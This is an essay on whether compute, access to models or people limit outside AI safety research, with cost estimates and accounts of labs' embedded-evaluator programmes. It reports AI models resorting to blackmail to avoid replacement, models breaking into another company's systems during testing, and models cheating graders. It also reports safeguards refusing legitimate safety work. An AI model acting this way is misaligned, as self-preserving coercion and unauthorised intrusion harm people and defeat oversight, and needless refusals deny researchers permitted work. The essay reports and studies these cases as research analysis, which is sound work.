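Gelles and her co-author Ronnie Kinoshita had expected researchers to put compute above everything else, but researchers did not. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, the two said they now think the reason is that academics with little compute had already settled into subfields and projects that needed less, and so were not especially worried. They added that more compute might still help the next set of researchers, or make it possible to solve problems that are out of reach today.

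One respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things," and saw enough such projects to fill several lifetimes.

Gil and Jha (2024) describe the same habit in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*. The AI researchers and scientific computing specialists at the workshop agreed that academics had become resigned to feasible work and that the available machines shaped their research agendas. Many participants would benefit from a national computing resource, so they had a reason to stress the problem. Gelles and Kinoshita had no such reason to report that academics fit their work to the available machines, since this weakens the main result of their survey.

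This kind of adaptation could hide most of a shortage from a survey. Suppose 100 people outside the labs each have a best idea for a project. Forty of the ideas need only a few chips, and sixty need a large cluster, which none of them has.

| What the person does | People | Still outside the labs to be surveyed? | Reports being blocked by compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a best idea that needs few chips | 40 | Yes | No |
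| Switches to a second-best idea that needs few chips | 35 | Yes | No |
| Attempts the large idea and has to cut it down | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Joins a frontier lab to pursue the large idea | 15 | No | – |

A survey of the 85 people who remain would find that 10 of them, or 12%, felt blocked by a lack of compute, even though the shortage changed what 60 of the original 100 did. The survey would miss the 35 who switched, especially if they did so years earlier and the questions covered only the past two years. A question about rejected projects would identify only those who had recently considered and rejected a large project, and people seldom plan projects they know they can't carry out.

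The loss to the field depends on how much less valuable researchers' second-best ideas are than their best ones. If they are 90% as valuable, the 35 people who switched have together lost the equivalent of 3.5 good projects, and if they are half as valuable, the loss is 17.5. Researchers who say they have plenty of good questions for small machines are in effect claiming that the loss is small. They may be right, but they have had years to get used to working on such questions and may underestimate the loss.

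Researchers adapt to other shortages too. A professor who can't hire engineers will avoid projects that need a lot of software, and may stop noticing the lack. Researchers' own accounts therefore understate the shortage of compute more than the shortage of staff only if researchers adapt more completely to the first. No one has measured the difference, but this seems plausible, because a group usually knows how many GPUs it has before it picks a project, while it often discovers halfway through that nobody has time to finish the work.

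A shortage of computing power can also be hard to tell apart from a shortage of people. Gil and Jha report that graduate students often run their group's cluster, replacing failed machines and updating software, while people who do similar experiments in industry are spared this work. A professor whose students spend a day a week on maintenance may well report too few students in a survey, even though better-run compute would relieve that shortage.

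In 2024 the typical academic could use four GPUs, and the median paper on foundation models used four. Researchers may have trimmed their projects to fit their machines, or universities may have bought about as many chips as most projects need. GPU use differed little between academic and industry papers, which favours the second explanation, because some industry authors could presumably have used more. But Hao and colleagues could study only research that people had carried out, and companies may not publish their largest experiments.

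### The question that would settle it

No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked safety researchers how much compute limits their work compared with other inputs. MATS has interviewed hiring managers about the staff they need, but an organisation that wants more staff may be even shorter of compute. The online appeal *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?* included a form asking researchers how much extra compute might accelerate their work, which is close to the right question, but the results don't seem to be public.

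A comment under that appeal suggests that some researchers who say they lack compute might only need a small amount of cash. Google was giving researchers free use of its AI chips, worth more than $50,000 a month in some cases. According to the commenter, many people never used them because they couldn't afford the $500 a month or less that Google charged for the accompanying cloud services.

A better survey would ask groups to choose between compute and cash. A funder could offer each safety group $100,000 of compute for the coming year, which it could not resell, and ask for the least cash it would accept instead. A group that would have spent all the money on compute anyway should ask for close to $100,000. A group with compute to spare might accept $20,000, because it could do more with part of an engineer's salary. The answers would show how much each group values extra compute relative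 to the best alternative it could buy, given whether it can find anyone suitable to hire.

To find the hidden constraint, the funder would have to ask each group to sketch the best project it could do with a supply of computing power guaranteed for three years, then repeat its question about that supply. A shorter guarantee would not be enough, because few people would change their field for a single year's credits. The survey should also include doctoral students who have not yet picked a topic and people who have left for the labs, because the researchers who stayed are the ones who learned to manage without much computing power.

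Enough people would probably take part, since *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend. A random sample of that size would give a margin of error of about nine percentage points at most, small enough to tell a majority from a fifth. Groups hoping for donated chips might exaggerate how much they valued them, so the funder should pick a few groups at random and give them the compute or cash they had chosen. Independent researchers could then judge whether the work that followed was any better, without knowing which groups had received compute and which had received cash.

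## Which kinds of safety research need large amounts of compute?

A safety project can need no chips at all or several million dollars' worth, so an average for the whole field would tell a funder little. Most of the difference depends on whether researchers only run a model or also train it, how large the model is, and how much text it processes. Models process text as tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter:

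running: operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

training: operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The cost also depends on how fast chips run in practice. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using about 20,000 H100-hours per model. By the formula, each chip did about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a third of its theoretical maximum. The estimates below assume that speed and a price of $2.50 per H100-hour, the rate in Hugging Face's review of model-testing costs, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Rental prices have risen this year, so current costs may be higher.

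### Theory, interpretability and fine-tuning

Theoretical work needs almost no compute. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), for example, uses definitions and proofs to study when an AI system can score well on a stated goal while doing badly on the intended one. Its main results don't require running an AI model. Theorists would need a compute budget only if they used AI agents to help with proofs.

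Interpretability researchers feed text to a model, record its activations (the internal numbers it computes) and look for patterns that explain its behaviour. Recording activations from a model with 7 billion parameters over 100 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly 75 minutes on one H100. That costs about $3, so a researcher can afford to repeat it many times.

Building tools for this work can take far more compute. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into parts that people can more easily interpret. Building it took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That is equivalent to at least 55,000 H100-hours, or about $140,000. Anyone can download Gemma Scope, so outside researchers need compute only to use it.

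Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data. Safety researchers use it to create models with a particular unwanted behavior, or to test how easily someone could remove a safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with text about dangerous biology removed. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, as an attacker might, to try to restore the missing knowledge. The models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 training steps.

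These attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, chips that calculate as fast as H100s but have more memory. At the H100 price, that would cost $85, or $340 if each of the four attacks took that long. Fifty attacks at $85 each would cost about $4,250, far less than the salary of the person running them.

### Why evaluation costs multiply

Evaluations measure what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The ones that need a lot of compute test agents, which are models that work through a long task with tools such as a web browser. An agent re-reads its own history at each step, so its token count climbs quickly. According to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour and billions for one that would take a week.

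The cost of an evaluation is a product, so an increase in any one factor multiplies the whole bill:

cost = models × tasks × repeats × tokens per run × price per token

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on input it has recently processed, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. If 98% of an agent's tokens are discounted input and 2% are output, the average price is about $2 per million tokens. The table applies that price to a hypothetical suite of 80 tasks.

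| Design | Runs | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, each task once, 1 million tokens per run | 80 | 80 million | $160 |
| Five repeats of each task | 400 | 400 million | $800 |
| Six models | 2,400 | 2.4 billion | $4,800 |
| 50 million tokens per run | 2,400 | 120 billion | $240,000 |

AISI used five repeats and a limit of 50 million tokens when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and other models on its harder cyber tasks, so both figures are realistic. The hypothetical suite would probably cost less than $240,000, because many runs finish well before the limit.

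An outside group that lowers the token limit to save money could conclude that a model is much less dangerous than it is. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's time horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as in coding. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

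The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models on nine benchmarks. It ran each combination of model and benchmark only once. Hugging Face estimates that running each combination eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Repeated runs matter because an agent that completes a task once may fail it on another try. On one benchmark of customer-service tasks, performance could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when evaluators required success on all eight runs.

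PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 to run once with one agent. Comparing six models with three runs each would cost more than $150,000. OpenAI, which made the benchmark, also released a version that doesn't run the code, because many groups couldn't afford the full version.

By contrast, a single run can be cheap even when the task is very hard. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. If the average costs were close to the medians, the 23 runs cost about $6,700 in total.

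The people who built Zero Energy almost certainly cost much more than the runs. AISI worked with a security company for five months to design, build and secure it. Four engineers on $150,000 a year would have cost $250,000 over that time, about 37 times the estimated bill for the runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, so the tests also depended on model access.

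However, one network is only one task. Running GPT-6 Astra on the nine general tests in Artificial Analysis's index cost $3,013, about 18 times the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. The leaderboard's $40,000 cost would pay for nearly 240 Zero Energy runs, and the cost of the version with eight repeats would pay for about 1,900.

Better methods can cut some of these costs. AISI has released a tool, introduced in *Optimal stopping*, that repeats each test only until its result is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper about the method, reports that it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials in nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. Savings on that scale would cut the cost of the $320,000 evaluation to between about $10,000 and $138,000.

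Shrinking a benchmark may save less compute when it tests agents on long tasks. Hugging Face reports that researchers can shrink older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 without much change in how models rank, but agent benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. On one web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171. An engineer who can find the cheaper combination may help an evaluation group more than a larger compute budget would.

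### Reinforcement learning and pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts usually takes much of the compute, especially when the model reasons at length before answering. Safety researchers want to study reinforcement learning because a model can learn to cheat its grader, and because labs use it to teach safer behaviour.

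The clearest public compute figure for a very large model comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company rather than a safety group. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a model with 671 billion parameters, took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 chip with slower links between chips. That is about 101,000 GPU-hours, or about $250,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The figure excludes the much larger cost of pretraining the model DeepSeek started from.

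An experiment usually needs several such runs. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of four grading schemes leads to the least cheating, and trains three models with each to check that the differences aren't due to chance. The twelve runs would cost about $3 million. Using a model a tenth the size would cost about a tenth as much, but a smaller model might not be capable enough to find the cheats that worry people.

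Changing pretraining takes a lot of compute because the model has to process its whole training set again. Tice and colleagues tested whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They compared an ordinary model with three others. For one, they removed most text about AI from the training data. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

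The team then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with one safe and one harmful option. In scenarios similar to those in the invented documents, the ordinary model chose the harmful option 45% of the time. The share fell to 31% with the text about AI removed, and to 9% with the documents about good behaviour added. In scenarios that the invented documents did not cover, adding the documents about good behaviour still reduced the share of harmful choices from 40% to 6%.

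The ordinary model started from one that O'Brien and colleagues had already trained, so the comparison needed three full runs, which took about 60,000 H100-hours in total, or $150,000. The CAIS cluster (25 H100e) would take about 100 days to complete them. But Tice and colleagues found that adding the documents only in the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit. Testing a new set of documents that way would take about 2,000 H100-hours, or $5,000.

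Training costs rise steeply with model size because developers usually train larger models on more data. A run with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens needs a hundred times the compute, so the $50,000 run would cost $5 million.

### Do safety findings need frontier models?

Researchers who agree on these prices still disagree about how often the expensive experiments are necessary. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason the company exists. Also in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Supporters of safety research on frontier models argue that some dangers, such as skilled deception, appear only in very capable models, and that a safety method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one.

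Sceptics answer that theory and small, old or open models are enough for most safety research. They also suspect that the labs' argument is an excuse for building more powerful systems.

One analysis from 2026 tested both views on 477 safety papers and posts, most of them from 2023 to 2025. A language model rated how much each main result depended on frontier capability. It classed 2.7% as impossible without a frontier model and 64% as possible with weaker models or none. For the other third, stronger models helped, but the researchers also showed the main effect on weaker ones. Among the most cited work, the share classed as needing a frontier model was 7.3%.

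The shares also varied by subject. All 43 theory papers and 87% of the interpretability papers were possible without frontier models. The share of papers that depended on frontier models was highest, at 8.9%, in research on controlling and monitoring models that may be untrustworthy, perhaps because weak models are less able to evade such measures. The classifications are rough. A person who checked ten papers agreed with the language model on only five, though none of the disagreements concerned the frontier-dependent category.

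A count of published papers can also understate the need for frontier models, because outside researchers who lack them tend to choose other projects. The labs' own papers are a better test, since their researchers could use the strongest models. Only 6% of the results in those papers needed a frontier model, and 47% needed nothing stronger than an ordinary model. This is strong evidence that most safety research doesn't need frontier models, although labs may keep private some of the work that depends most on them.

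Safety research can require a frontier model without requiring much compute. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) placed models in a simulated company where they faced replacement and could blackmail an executive to prevent it. The study included Anthropic's newest models, but DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, also resorted to blackmail in 79% of the main trials. Running such a scenario 100 times on each of 16 models, with 5,000 tokens per run, would take 8 million tokens. Even at $50 per million tokens, that would cost only $400, which a small nonprofit could afford.

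*Deliberative Alignment* (2024) is closer to the kind of research the labs have in mind. Before releasing its o1 model, OpenAI trained it to reason about written safety rules and then answer. At the time, no outsider could have run the experiment at any price. The month after the paper came out, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in a similar way, and outsiders who could pay for the training could then try the idea.

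*Alignment Pretraining* came from outside the labs and used models far smaller than frontier ones, yet it cost more than most outside groups can afford. Projects like this best support the case for compute, because the team already had the idea and the skill and needed many GPU-hours to test it. However, a model choosing the safe option in a short scenario doesn't show that it would behave safely as a capable agent, and a result from a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not hold for a much larger one. A frontier lab could check this cheaply by adding the documents to a training run it had already planned, while outsiders would have to pay for the whole run.

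The capability gap between open-weight and closed frontier models is narrowing. In mid-2026 AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. But AISI cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will match more recent jumps, such as Mythos Preview's. If the lag stays short, outside researchers can study many frontier behaviours by waiting less than a year, though that delay matters when the aim is to warn people about a new danger.

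The best open models are also large. A model with 671 billion parameters needs 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. A server with eight H100s has only 640, so the model needs two servers. Two servers cost $40 an hour, so a MATS fellow's $12,000 allowance would last about 300 hours. That may be enough for one careful project, but not for months of trial and error. Paid API calls are often cheaper because many customers share the same chips, but a researcher can't use them to see or change the model's internals.

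### How academics lost ground

Academic research moved away from large training runs before most of the field turned to chatbots. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models. Among those in the top quarter for compute relative to others of their time, the share built by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one.

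Besiroglu and colleagues also counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers. From 2012 to 2021, when such words became 10% more common in a topic, the share of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.7%. In language modelling it fell by 2.8%. This is a crude measure, and companies may have moved into these topics for commercial reasons. The team also notes that academics often lack the engineers to run large clusters and have more varied interests, so more chips alone might not have enabled them to keep up.

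Many academics turned to models that companies had already trained, such as BERT, an early language model that Google released in 2018. The number of papers studying BERT and related models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when it reached 65. Academics could still do useful work this way, but they had less control over which models they studied and how companies had trained them.

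Later evidence is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that academic and industry researchers publishing on foundation models used similar numbers of GPUs, which is consistent with most people in the field building on finished models. Tice and colleagues trained three new 6.9-billion-parameter models outside the labs, which few academics could have done in 2022. But the cost of testing models has risen. Hugging Face argues that a group able to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model can no longer assume it can afford the benchmarks that the field takes seriously. The prices it cites support this, though it doesn't count the groups that have abandoned an evaluation for lack of money.

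### Where compute can bind

Compute is most likely to be the main limit where it costs more than the people who use it. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year in total and spends six months on a project, the labour costs $75,000. The table divides the compute bill for several designs by that amount.

| Research | Compute cost | Compute ÷ labour |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty fine-tuning attacks on a 6.9-billion-parameter model | $4,250 | 0.06 |
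| Two models on one cyber range, 23 runs | $6,700 | 0.09 |
| Nine agents on nine benchmarks, once | $40,000 | 0.5 |
| Three pretraining runs at 6.9 billion parameters | $150,000 | 2 |
| Nine agents on nine benchmarks, eight times | $320,000 | 4 |
| Twelve reinforcement-learning runs at R1-Zero's scale | $3 million | 40 |

The larger projects would need more than one person for six months, so their ratios of compute cost to staff cost are too high. But even if the reinforcement-learning project took five people a year, compute would still cost four times as much as their time.

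A group that can pay its researchers can usually also pay for the compute it needs for theory, most interpretability and most fine-tuning. If it can't get that compute, a small change to its grant should solve the problem. Doubling its compute budget would probably add little research. An interpretability group would need far more compute to build its own tools on the scale of Gemma Scope, or to study very large open models every day.

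An evaluation group that is short of compute may have to test fewer models and do fewer repeat runs, which makes its results less certain, or stop agents early, which makes the models look weaker than they are. A larger budget helps with both problems, but only if the group already has good tasks to run. Building those tasks can take a team months, as with Zero Energy, so a new evaluation group probably needs engineers first and a large compute budget once its tasks are ready.

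A shortage of compute can be most limiting for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on large models. A group with a good idea may be unable to run even one convincing comparison, and a smaller experiment may not answer the question. These projects also need people who can keep hundreds of chips working together for weeks. A group that already has such people could use extra compute quickly, but other groups would have to recruit them before they could use a large donation of chips.

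## Is the shortage one of compute or of access to models?

The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers, and customers send text and get text back. Even with thousands of idle GPUs, an outside group can't inspect the model's activations, fine-tune it or switch off its safeguards, because the group doesn't have the parameters. It could train its own model, but it would then be studying a different one.

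Labs have sometimes given outside researchers compute more readily than access to their models. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an overview from the period when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, lists free credits separately from early access, fine-tuning, activations and "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic was then giving some researchers $1,000 or more in credits, but only one outsider had deeper access to its models, so a researcher with credits could still have been unable to fine-tune its best model. Google DeepMind allowed no fine-tuning of its frontier models. OpenAI offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 and let a few academics fine-tune GPT-4.

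### Five sources of the access gap

The mid-2026 essay on model access for third parties describes five ways lab employees could end up with better models than outsiders. Its author expected the first to do the most harm and the last the least.

| Source of the gap | Can money fix it? |
|---|---|
| The lab never releases its best model | No |
| The lab uses a model for months before releasing it | No |
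| Safeguards block legitimate work | No, the lab has to grant an exemption |
| High prices and rate limits | Prices yes, rate limits only if the lab will sell more capacity |
| Outsiders lack fine-tuning and similar tools | Not for a closed model |

In June, the author thought the models then arriving might be the last that labs released widely. Some readers doubted this, because labs need better products to keep their revenue growing, and OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra in September. But a lab could still withhold a later, more dangerous model, and outsiders might not be able to earn an exception through good security. Anthropic first offered its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations whose software would be catastrophic for an attacker to compromise, so a safety nonprofit would not have qualified even with perfect security. Anthropic estimated that, for most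 of the organisations in the programme, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Release delays have harmed outsiders little so far, since each model has been only somewhat better than the last. To show how that might change, the essay borrows a forecast in which, by February 2029, a lab's newest models speed up its software research 84-fold. Models three months older speed it up 9-fold, and models six months older 3.3-fold. The forecast is speculative, and the author thinks it overstates the loss to outsiders because they often do work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up programming.

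The essay is more optimistic about cost, and suggests that philanthropists could cover even a bill of billions of dollars.

The author ranks fine-tuning last, mainly thinking of outsiders who use models for their own work, who would probably be served well by a model tuned for a lab's staff. One reply pointed out that people who study models have different needs, such as fine-tuning, access to internals and the ability to write the opening of a model's answer. Much outside safety research studies models, so the lack of these tools probably deserves a higher rank. The same reply argued that there is hope for wider access, because labs will increasingly want to guard against misuse by their own employees, and fine-tuning tools secure enough for that would also be safer to offer to outsiders.

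### Do safeguards get in the way of safety research?

Labs train public models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that block suspicious ones. The essay's author guessed that these safeguards would not widen the gap much, partly because no safety researchers seemed to be complaining about refusals.

Several commenters reported that safeguards had interfered with their work. One said that cyber safeguards had recently been a "huge issue" for research on controlling untrustworthy models. The safeguards on Claude Fable, the public version of Anthropic's top model, interfered with a broader range of work. A strategy researcher said they had been blocked fairly often in about five days of using Fable, even though they were just reviewing documents and thinking through questions. Another commenter reported that Fable refused anything involving pretraining,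 even with toy models.

Others had no such trouble. One had put about 2 million tokens of interpretability work on small models through Fable, though with carefully neutral wording. This person asked for examples of refusals, and the commenter who had complained about pretraining found fewer than expected and admitted having given up quickly. That commenter had also stopped using Fable for such work for fear that it might quietly give worse answers, which would not show up in a count of refusals.

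These are anecdotes from soon after the model's release, and Anthropic may have adjusted the classifiers since. They suggest that safeguards are a serious obstacle to research on cyber misuse and on AI control, and an occasional nuisance in other areas. A larger budget would not get the blocked requests through.

Safeguards can distort evaluations, because a model that refuses a task can look like one that can't do it. A METR researcher wrote that always having to work under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well AI can do AI research. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without such restrictions to test. Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, had no version of Fable without the strict classifiers for AI research at the time of the discussion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that evaluators should get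 the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, but each lab still largely decides whether to provide it.

### Too little time and too few requests

In July 2026, some people who test models before release told Axios that they now had days for work that used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers also said that researchers often had to share a single endpoint, the address to which they send requests, and soon reached its usage cap. Benchmarks that could test the newest models' security skills were also becoming too expensive, because larger tests used more compute.

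Only the last complaint is about the evaluators' own compute, and even there compute is not the only cost. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost at least $500,000 before any model ran.

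The complaints about time and caps concern access, and money runs out of uses quickly when either is tight. The amount of testing an evaluator can do is the smaller of two quantities:

tokens processed = min(budget ÷ price per token, rate limit × testing time)

Suppose an evaluator has $240,000 to run a test suite that needs 120 billion tokens at $2 per million. The lab gives it access for two weeks, with a limit of a million tokens a minute. The evaluator can then process about 20 billion tokens, a sixth of the suite, and about $200,000 goes unspent. With only three days of access, it can spend less than $9,000. In both cases, doubling the rate limit would double the amount of testing, but a larger budget would not increase it.

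The cap may still reflect a shortage of compute at the lab, which has to take chips from customers or its own researchers to serve the evaluators. A funder could offer to pay for reserved capacity, but the lab would have to agree.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows, limited endpoints and expensive benchmarks all felt "downstream" of labs giving access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. This explanation is convincing for the windows and endpoints but less convincing for the benchmarks, because a long test with many repeats would cost just as much if the law guaranteed access.

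METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible. It ran a small number of tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. More chips would not have let METR check many of those scores in ten days.

Even a long testing period may start too late. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The paper proposes putting evaluators inside the lab with the same access as employees.

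### Evaluators inside the labs

In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six people received company equipment, workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories, and it decides what falls within them.

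The arrangement included compute, but its main value was access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it mostly used for data analysis. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. An outside group with its own data centre could not have done this study, because it depended on Anthropic's records and what its employees knew.

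Readers still can't check much of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. This offer also includes compute. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays for the compute but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. For six weeks from early December, the Transluce team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and read their raw reasoning. The team can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce isn't allowed to publish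 results about internal-only models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. OpenAI promises Apollo "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", according to terms quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

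METR's part shows how access can save an outsider compute. METR is due to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and will be able to sample from versions of the model saved during the run and read records of the model's behaviour. The run probably used far more compute than DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero, and METR can study it without having to repeat it.

None of this matches the "employee level" access that Sam Altman pledged in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the pledge unmet.

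Free compute from a lab also complicates an evaluator's independence. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its cash budget therefore understates how much compute it uses, and a lab could slow its work by withdrawing the tokens. Donors could pay for replacements, but only for models the lab still let METR use. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it.

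These programmes reach a few dozen people at most. An academic or a small nonprofit outside them usually has the same access as any other customer.

### Can open-weight models replace access?

A researcher who lacks access to a closed model can download an open-weight one instead. Nobody has to approve the project, and the researcher can read every activation, remove the safeguards and retrain the model as often as the budget allows. For this kind of work, access depends on having enough chips. Renting the two servers that one of the largest open models needs would cost about $350,000 a year. If open models are good enough, access to closed ones matters less, and the case for giving outsiders compute is stronger.

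Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts open models six to seven months behind the leaders in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, when the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In April, DeepSeek said that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek's estimate deserves some caution because it concerns its own model, and the lag may differ for abilities other than hacking.

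Open models are probably further behind the models that lab employees use. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that is six or seven months behind released models is nine or ten months behind the lab's internal one.

Answering some questions requires access to a particular closed model, however good open models become. Researchers can't learn from an open model like GLM-5.3 whether OpenAI's monitors catch misbehaviour inside OpenAI, or whether Anthropic's latest training run taught Claude to cheat. Even with an open model, researchers have only the records its developer chose to publish, so they may be able to study the finished model in detail but not how it came to behave as it does.

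### When a compute complaint is about access

A funder can sort most complaints by asking whether the group could run its experiment next month if it had unlimited money for chips and tokens at market prices. If so, the group is short of compute. This is true of an evaluation team that can afford only one run of each task on a released model, and of an experienced team that wants to retrain a large open model. A team that has only three days with an unreleased model, or one that needs a closed model's activations, is short of access, because more chips and tokens would not let it run its experiment.

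The answer also depends on the kind of research. Evaluators rely heavily on labs' permission, and someone at METR once wrote that labs' willingness to share access and information limited METR's work more than its own capacity or expertise did. An evaluator has an obvious interest in asking for more access, but METR admitted in the same discussion that it was short of capacity. Researchers who train models or study open ones run short of computing power much sooner.

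A shortage of access can also become a shortage of compute. Today, a group needs OpenAI's permission to fine-tune a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra and see whether its safeguards survive. If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, the group may be able to download a comparable model by the spring of 2027, but it will then have to pay for the compute to run it.

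## Why do funders say that people and projects are scarcer than compute?

Many outside groups could run larger experiments on open models, or test closed ones more thoroughly, with more funding. The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has plenty of money. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Yet its staff mostly describe their difficulty as a shortage of people to do the work or to assess grants for it.

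Such statements can mix up four claims: that the field has too few senior researchers to mentor newcomers, that funders receive too few strong proposals, that too few people start new organisations, and that there are too few grantmakers. Some of these claims have better evidence than others. They also have different implications for compute. A lack of mentors limits what a research group can do with extra chips, while a lack of grantmakers delays funding for everything, including chips.

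### Senior researchers

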